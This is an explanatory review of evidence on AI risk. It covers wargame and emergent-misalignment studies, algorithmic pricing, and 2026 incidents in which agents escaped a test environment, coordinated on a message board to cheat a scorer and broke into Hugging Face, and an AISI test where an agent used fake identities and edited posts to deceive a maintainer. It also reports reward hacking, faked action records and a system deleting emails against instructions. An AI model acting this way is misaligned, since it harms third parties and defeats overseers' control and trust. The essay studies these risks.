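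The researchers had made sure the model had information on how to cheat, but nobody had asked it to. It attempted to cheat much more often when they trained it further with the score as its reward. A developer who uses one AI to grade another during training may therefore reward the model being graded for fooling the grader.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had language models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated conflicts, occasionally as far as nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, once gave "I just want to have peace in the world" as its reason for a full nuclear attack. A model that gives such a reason may not be following any strategy.

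Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested much more capable models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games in all, six between each pair and one between each model and a copy of itself. The players led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention they announced. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

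By Payne's count, 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

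Some of the models' reasoning resembled the commitment problem, in which a country attacks now because it cannot trust a rival that will soon be stronger. In every game about a shift in power, the reasoning included arguments for acting before the balance changed. But the scenario included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, so the idea did not have to come from the models.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and three quarters of those with a deadline. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have made the model look much more restrained than it was. However, Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from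 that of the scenario.

The 95% figure may include games in which the models threatened to use nuclear weapons but never did. Payne counted every action above a certain point on his scale as tactical use, but some of those actions are threats of a larger strike. Claude described one such threat as a way to apply pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use".

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by asking models for advice on separate scenarios. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model.

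| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play a whole crisis against another model | Choose one of a few options for a country |
| Amount of data | 21 games, 329 turns | 380,560 answers |
| Nuclear use | Counted in 95% of games | Under 2% of answers on escalation, for every model |
| Nuclear threats | By at least one side in every game | 8% to 22% of answers on escalation, depending on the model |
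| Backing down | No concession in any game | Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of the games would include it at least once. A large difference remains, and the choice of models cannot explain all of it, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games it had an opponent, a history of broken promises and a contest to win, while Jensen and colleagues gave it a single question and no opponent.

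So neither study gives a single, general rate at which language models would use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues also found that a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and that on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of it is a fault in the models.

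The inconsistency is better evidence than the 95% figure for deciding what to work on. If a general asks the same question twice and only one answer contains a nuclear threat, the general can't rely on the model, whether or not it is too aggressive on average.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments test how models behave in a particular situation. Work on emergent misalignment tests whether training on a narrow task can change a model's character more broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. When the researchers asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes answered normally and sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humanity.

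In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which in the original data was secretly harming the user it was supposed to help.

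One explanation is that models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together, so training that brings out one trait of a malicious character may bring out others. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies this because those traits could include sadism and spite.

Less obviously harmful data can have a similar effect. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), researchers produced emergent misalignment with examples of reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. In another case study, emergent misalignment arose from data that contained no misaligned behaviour.

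The reward-hacking result matters because models sometimes learn to cheat during ordinary training, without anyone giving them examples. But learning to cheat does not always lead to other bad behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The models learned to cheat, and they also cheated in new kinds of task. One, GPT-OSS 120b, often wrote "let's cheat" while working out what to do. Yet the researchers saw essentially no bad behaviour in tests of the models' character.

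One reader suggested two possible reasons. Safety training may have weakened the link between cheating and malice. Or the models may have imitated the cheating but otherwise harmless coding assistants common in their training data, rather than a villain. Neither idea has much evidence yet.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 fairly small models by reinforcement learning in three environments that the models could exploit. Models that learned from their own attempts kept some protection against harmful behaviour, because they seldom produced the worst behaviour. Training on material the models had not produced themselves bypassed that protection, which may help explain why examples written by others can change a model so much. Larger models were safer in some of the environments and more harmful in others.

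The definition of misalignment also affects the result. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow written rules of character, then tested them and found no egregious misalignment. Its test did, however, flag between 15% and 40.5% of their answers as subtly misaligned, compared with 1% for gpt-oss-20b. Some of the flagged answers were politically sensitive, which is much less serious than wanting to enslave humanity.

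### Inoculation prompting

The computer security class example suggests a remedy. If a model turns malicious because its training data seem to show a malicious assistant, developers can change what the data imply by adding an instruction during training to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as "write code with security holes". This is called inoculation prompting. The model can then learn the examples as instruction-following, without becoming more malicious in general. The instruction is removed when people later use the model, and if the method has worked, the model does not show the unwanted behaviour.

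The Center on Long-Term Risk led work on this technique and reports that it can prevent emergent misalignment. It adds that Anthropic found the method effective against misalignment caused by reward hacking. The two groups' success is encouraging, and the method is easy to apply because it mainly requires adding some text to the training data.

However, developers can write the instruction only if they already know roughly what is wrong with the data. If a model finds a way to cheat that nobody has noticed, they may not know what the instruction should say. The technique also changes what a model learns from bad examples, rather than removing malice it already has.

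### Does competition teach spite?

Emergent misalignment covers many kinds of bad behaviour. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* focuses on spite, partly because a spiteful preference may last longer than other habits, since agents generally try to preserve their preferences.

One worry is that AI systems could learn it from competitive games, which developers already have a harmless reason to use. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, has models play against themselves to improve their reasoning, using zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses.

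Selfish and spiteful players behave the same way in a zero-sum game. Suppose two players always divide 20 points. A selfish player wants as many points as possible. A spiteful player also counts each point the other gets as half a point lost to itself. If the spiteful player gets *x* points, the other gets 20 − *x*, and the spiteful player values the result at *x* − 0.5(20 − *x*), or 1.5*x* − 10. This value rises with *x*, so the spiteful player makes the same choices as a selfish one. Both then get the same rewards, so training does not favor selfishness over spite.

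The difference appears only in other games. If each player must choose between 10 points for both sides and 9 points for itself with nothing for the other, the selfish player takes the 10. The spiteful player values the first option at 10 − 5 = 5 and the second at 9, so it gives up a point to hurt its rival. An experiment would have to train models on zero-sum games and then offer them choices like this one.

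No one appears to have published results from such an experiment. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether training on such games leads to spite, but had not published the work as of its 2025 review. Taylor describes related experiments in which Maxime Riché trained models to act spitefully in simple games and tested whether they also did so in other settings. Those experiments could show that trained spite carries over to new settings, but not that competition creates it.

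The closest published evidence concerns selfishness. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) took models that tended to cooperate and trained them with reinforcement learning on games that mix shared and opposing interests. The models became opportunistic and learned to exploit others, including more advanced commercial models. That is worrying for multi-agent risk, but exploiting a rival for gain is different from accepting a loss to harm one. The researchers then adapted a training method that accounts for how other players learn, to try to make models cooperate without being exploited.

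### From test results to the risk of catastrophe

A failure rate from one of these experiments measures how often a model failed in a situation the researchers had built. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, someone would also need to know several things that none of the experiments measures: how often similar situations will arise, how much power the systems will have, how often people will step in, and whether the damage would be permanent.

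Good results have a similar problem. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a system making a million decisions a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, which is doubtful when a deadline or a change of country can alter a model's answers so much.

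Testing more capable models will not remove this difficulty. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most standard safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful during reinforcement learning. Taylor admits that nobody can simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems well enough to check whether a test for spite predicts their behavior, and that this may never be possible.

Experiments are more useful for comparing remedies. If the same change to training makes several models less malicious in several kinds of test, developers have a reason to try it on the next model, even if they don't know how likely a catastrophe is. Such a result would be evidence of tractability, which s-risk research has had very little of. The evidence would be stronger if the remedy also worked on spite that a model had developed on its own, but researchers first have to find out whether models develop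 it at all.

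## Incidents in markets, tests and deployment

Real incidents don't have the artificial set-ups that limit laboratory results, but their causes are harder to isolate. The most informative incidents have a comparison group or a detailed record of what the systems did.

### Trading and pricing programs

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). US regulators traced this "Flash Crash" to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index. The trader used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

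Such a rule can create a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs then trade the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the first program sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. During the crash, other traders withdrew from the market and some securities traded at absurd prices.

The Flash Crash shows that simple programs can together cause serious trouble even when each follows its instructions. But one trader also contributed by carelessly omitting a price limit that would have restrained the selling, and most of the damage lasted less than a day.

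Pricing software has had a slower effect. It became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the gap between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it. No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

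Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because stations that expect their profits to rise may be more likely to buy it. The researchers therefore relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which depends partly on decisions at headquarters. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average rise in margins at roughly 15%. For a station that made 10 cents a litre, that would add about 1.5 cents.

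Margins did not rise at stations without local rivals, which should also have gained if the software merely predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, which leaves the rival little to gain from cutting. The pricing programs in Calvano's laboratory study discouraged undercutting in a similar way.

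Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively. Another possible explanation is that competing stations bought the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Regulators would need to know which explanation is right, because they could deal with a shared supplier directly, but separate programs that learn not to compete are harder to police. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them.

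This is both a multi-agent failure and a present harm, since drivers have already paid for it. The evidence is also unusually good, because the researchers could compare adopters with thousands of other stations.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a practice target and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended them to have no contact with one another or with the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that later joined an attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

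OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to May. During training, the company had accidentally given some agents tasks that needed files they could not reach. One agent left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking others to upload a missing file if they found it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, using the store as a message board. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the store. A security alert led staff to the activity on 27 June, but they decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found, replaced the store with a fresh copy and resumed testing on 7 July.

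The next evening, an agent with an impossible task started a new message board with a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

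The agents mostly discussed how to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target, and could have got a perfect score by submitting it. But they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had not set up. At least 7% of the records contain actions that agents had faked, apparently all as small trials.

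The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands there. Hundreds of agents left their tasks to help, and a total of about 700 took part. Early on 12 July a large share of them suddenly stopped, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

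The agents had obtained private data, passwords for internal systems and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They had also used a customer's account on another online service and taken over a user's application on Modal, a cloud provider. On 19 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems, which set off the alert that began OpenAI's investigation. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

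Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join. The agents' written reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made soon after the attack, that the AI had not known it was hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits the evidence, since the agents seem to have wanted information.

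### What the number of agents added

Having many agents helps even if they never communicate, because at least one is more likely to get lucky. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into Hugging Face, 1,200 isolated agents would have about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. The message board let the other agents use what one discovered. Individual agents made the main breakthroughs in the attack, so a single agent might have broken in alone, though it could hardly have followed up so many leads in two days.

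Some of the cheating research did require a group. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not see how the scorer responded. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to take part. The agent that did most to organise this work sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that began with it.

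Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. A rerun with the same number of agents and no message board would give a clearer answer.

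The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group counts as a multi-agent risk in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and a company could spend months testing one agent in isolation without seeing it. The break-in might not count, since a single agent might have managed it.

### Why it happened and what it means for priorities

The two reports point to causes that developers can address. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks (22% of the total) that no model had ever solved. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board. Training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting round restrictions, and the model got round them more often as training went on.

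Checking that tasks are solvable and that agents cannot share tools would therefore be useful whatever one thinks about extinction. OpenAI also reports that in later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when it used the instructions and software that customers get. This preliminary, self-reported result is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about internal testing, where developers often remove such protections on purpose.

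The attack is also a problem for the checkpoints argument, according to which people will notice a growing danger and step in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. When it did step in, in early July, it dealt with the security weakness but didn't recognise the importance of the message board, and it restarted the tests two days after taking the store offline.

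One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". People worried about existential risk have good reason to take it seriously. AI agents escaped an environment built to contain them, gained unauthorized access, and continued for days before their developer noticed. Many stories of AI takeover begin that way, but the later steps did not happen here. The agents were after a test score, Hugging Face shut them out, and the damage was far from permanent.

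The attack provides much less evidence about s-risks. The agents pursued a goal at other people's expense, but they showed no sign of spite and mostly cooperated with one another.

OpenAI chose which dates the independent investigation covered, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more material than people could read. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and called for neutral investigators with full access. The basic facts of the break-in are well established because Hugging Face detected it separately. The account of the agents' motives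 is less certain. It is also uncertain whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was outside the investigation's scope.

### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

A smaller incident that month did not involve a large group of agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described it in its *Incident Report* in August 2026. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

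In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
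| Who acted | About 700 agents joined the attack | Mostly one agent |
| Internet access | Agents got round a block | AISI allowed it |
| What went wrong | Agents broke into a company's systems | An agent tried to deceive people into accepting harmful code |
| How people found out | Hugging Face detected the break-in, and OpenAI linked it to its agents a week after it ended | AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic after three days |
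| Known damage | Theft of private data, code and passwords | None |

The causes were similar. AISI's agents were persistent, the challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid targeting people online because it had not thought models with alignment training would need that instruction.

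Unlike most incidents, this one has a known number of attempts. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' protections against misuse, so the figures do not apply to ordinary users.

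In a similar incident at OpenAI, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the package store. Evaluators who test one agent at a time can therefore still face a multi-agent problem unless they remove what each agent leaves behind.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, lets researchers watch agents interact in public. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted more than two million registered agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 active agents over the site's first eight months, though they wrote more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

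*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. If agents at work behave the same way, an agent that seems safe on its own might conform to a badly behaved group, as most agents on the OpenAI message board did.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives a more sceptical account, suggesting that much of the activity on Moltbook may be a shallow imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange. Language models have learned from a great deal of human conversation online, so they could reproduce its patterns without influencing one another much.

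It is also unclear how much of the activity comes from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users, but people can tell their agents what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, and cites a news report that a security fault let anyone take control of any agent on the site. An alarming post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do on their own. OpenAI's records are much better evidence of this because they include the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

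### Harms from deployed systems

Most harms from AI in everyday use get less investigation than these. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a report on AI systems that exceeded their limits. One system deleted and archived large volumes of a user's emails without consent, and admitted that this broke explicit instructions. Another had instructions not to change some computer code but started a second process that changed it.

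The system's admission is weak evidence by itself, because language models sometimes give false accounts of what they have done. A log of the email account would be better evidence. If the admission is accurate, the harm was real but modest, and an obvious partial remedy is to make the system ask before it deletes anything. The Dutch welfare scandal harmed people far more seriously, and its victims would gain little from better security around AI tests.

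Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of such cases. They help show what kinds of failure occur, but their totals depend heavily on what people notice and publish. A dramatic failure at a famous company is likely to attract journalists, while someone who loses a job offer because of a biased program may never learn why. The German petrol stations are an extreme example, because there was no single event to report. Drivers paid slightly more each time, and only a statistical study revealed the increase.

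The total also depends on what counts as one incident. AISI's case could be one incident, ten or 19. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or several, depending on whether the other victims count separately.

Companies have reasons to hide some failures and advertise others. According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, since the victim announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Still, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

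### Rates and quiet years

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often AI systems fail unless we also knew how much people used them. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, while the number of tasks people give to AI rises from one million to four million. The rate has fallen from one incident in 10,000 tasks to one in 20,000, even though there were more incidents. Someone choosing between research projects would also need to know how much harm each incident did.

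The record is even less informative about catastrophes that have never happened. If the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI were 20% a year, the chance of three years without one would still be about 51%. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance would be 97%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence about extinction, since only survivors can look at the record.

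Unlike extinction, an s-risk could leave survivors to record it. But many proposed s-risks require technology that does not exist yet, such as digital minds or settlements around other stars, so optimists and pessimists would both expect to have seen no such catastrophe by now.

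## Studies of what the public and researchers think

Incidents cannot show how likely an existential catastrophe is, so people who want a number often quote AI researchers' estimates. Public opinion matters because politicians and donors respond to it. Many critics of the focus on extinction worry about this influence because they think warnings of doom draw attention away from people AI is already harming.

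### The distraction argument

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The public, politicians and funders have limited attention to give to AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up much of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial claimed that doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another, attracts investment to AI companies, weakens calls for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Thorstad similarly argued in a 2024 blog post that companies use the subject to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they do now, and that politicians use it to hide their inaction.

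The UK House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords committee thought catastrophe less likely than harms such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule it out. The article also argues that when wealthy countries put extinction first, they attract more investment to the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the costs.

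Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They identify four effects that such talk is said to have: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

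Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs remain. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to stop a superintelligence.

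California is a good counterexample to the claim that extinction has captured legislators' attention. But much of the other evidence shows only that attention to present harms has not fallen, while the argument is that it is lower than it would have been without warnings about extinction. If public interest in biased algorithms doubled after ChatGPT appeared, it might have tripled had nobody mentioned extinction. Only a comparison between people who heard the warnings and similar people who did not could show whether the warnings reduced interest.

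### An experimental test

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that made such a comparison, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

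The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

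The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. "Significant" means the change passed the usual statistical test after a correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not asked | +0.25, significant |
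| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Reading the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The only result that fits the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not reproduce. Judging by the third experiment's reported figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in every group of that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

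These experiments are the best available evidence on whether reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses, and they strongly suggest that it doesn't. Their main weakness is that they were run in 2024, a year after the Statement on AI Risk was in the news, so many people in the control group had probably already heard the same warnings. The experiments therefore measure the effect of reading five more headlines, and several years of public debate could have had a larger effect.

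### What polls add

Participants in these experiments worried less about extinction than about immediate harms, yet polls suggest that most people take extinction seriously. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55% and 65% in each country said that AI destroying humanity was almost certain, a substantial risk or a moderate risk. Between 45% and 51% wanted developers to pause work on more powerful systems.

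These results are compatible, because someone can think extinction is fairly likely and job losses much more likely. A poll only about extinction would not measure the second opinion. "Somewhat likely" and "moderate risk" also mean different probabilities to different people. The Politico poll began five days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a widely reported warning about AI. That warning may have raised the poll's figures, although the American poll had found a majority almost a year earlier.

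Neither poll shows that fear of extinction makes people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public engagement. They tested campaign messages and concluded that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for effective campaign messages, which are not necessarily about the most important risks. But if they are right, extinction is a poor subject for capturing the public's attention, and the second premise of the distraction argument is doubtful when applied to the public.

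### Money, laws and researchers' time

Discussion of long-term risks might still distract officials and donors from present ones, even if it does not distract the public. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that such discussion is "not automatically" at the expense of present risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that her study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

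Survey respondents can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, but a parliamentary committee with time for only ten hearings cannot hold ten on each, however worried its members are about both. Hearings on welfare software could therefore fall from eight to three even if the public's ratings stayed the same.

Even when a donor's budget is fixed, funding research on extinction diverts money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work. If a donor gives $10 million to extinction research, work on present harms loses $10 million if she would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software, but nothing if she would have given the money to a museum. In the museum case, its share of all spending on AI risk still falls. Many donors came to AI through concern about the long-term future and might never have considered funding audits.

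The evidence on institutions is limited. Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics are still being funded and that Google searches on the subject have held steady or grown. Both findings suggest that attention has not collapsed, but it may still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. California's laws are more informative because legislators had proposals of both kinds to consider, though one state in one year is a small sample. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers shows what researchers published, but not what they would otherwise have studied.

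A better test would track the grants or hearings of many institutions before and after each took up extinction risk, and compare them with similar institutions that did not. No one seems to have done this. Until someone does, the distraction argument is still a reasonable worry about institutions with fixed budgets, though it poorly describes how ordinary people react to the news.

### What AI researchers expect

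The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has run it four times since 2016. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In one question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording from the 2023 survey and reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly different version. The December 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by Portfolio.

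| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before it began | In the range 40–60% | 50.5% |

Half the researchers gave the median figure or less, but the mean is much higher because some gave very high figures. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, just 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

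The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who answers 10% might assign nearly all of that probability to disempowerment. Press coverage often omits this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

#### Who answers

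The Harvard audience's average estimate was about three times the researchers', which shows how much selection can matter. People who choose to attend a public event on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. But selection may not explain the whole gap, because the event's survey offered ranges instead of letting people choose any number, and it took place more than two years later.

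AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by inviting everyone it could reach who had published in 2023 in any of six leading conferences and journals. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained.

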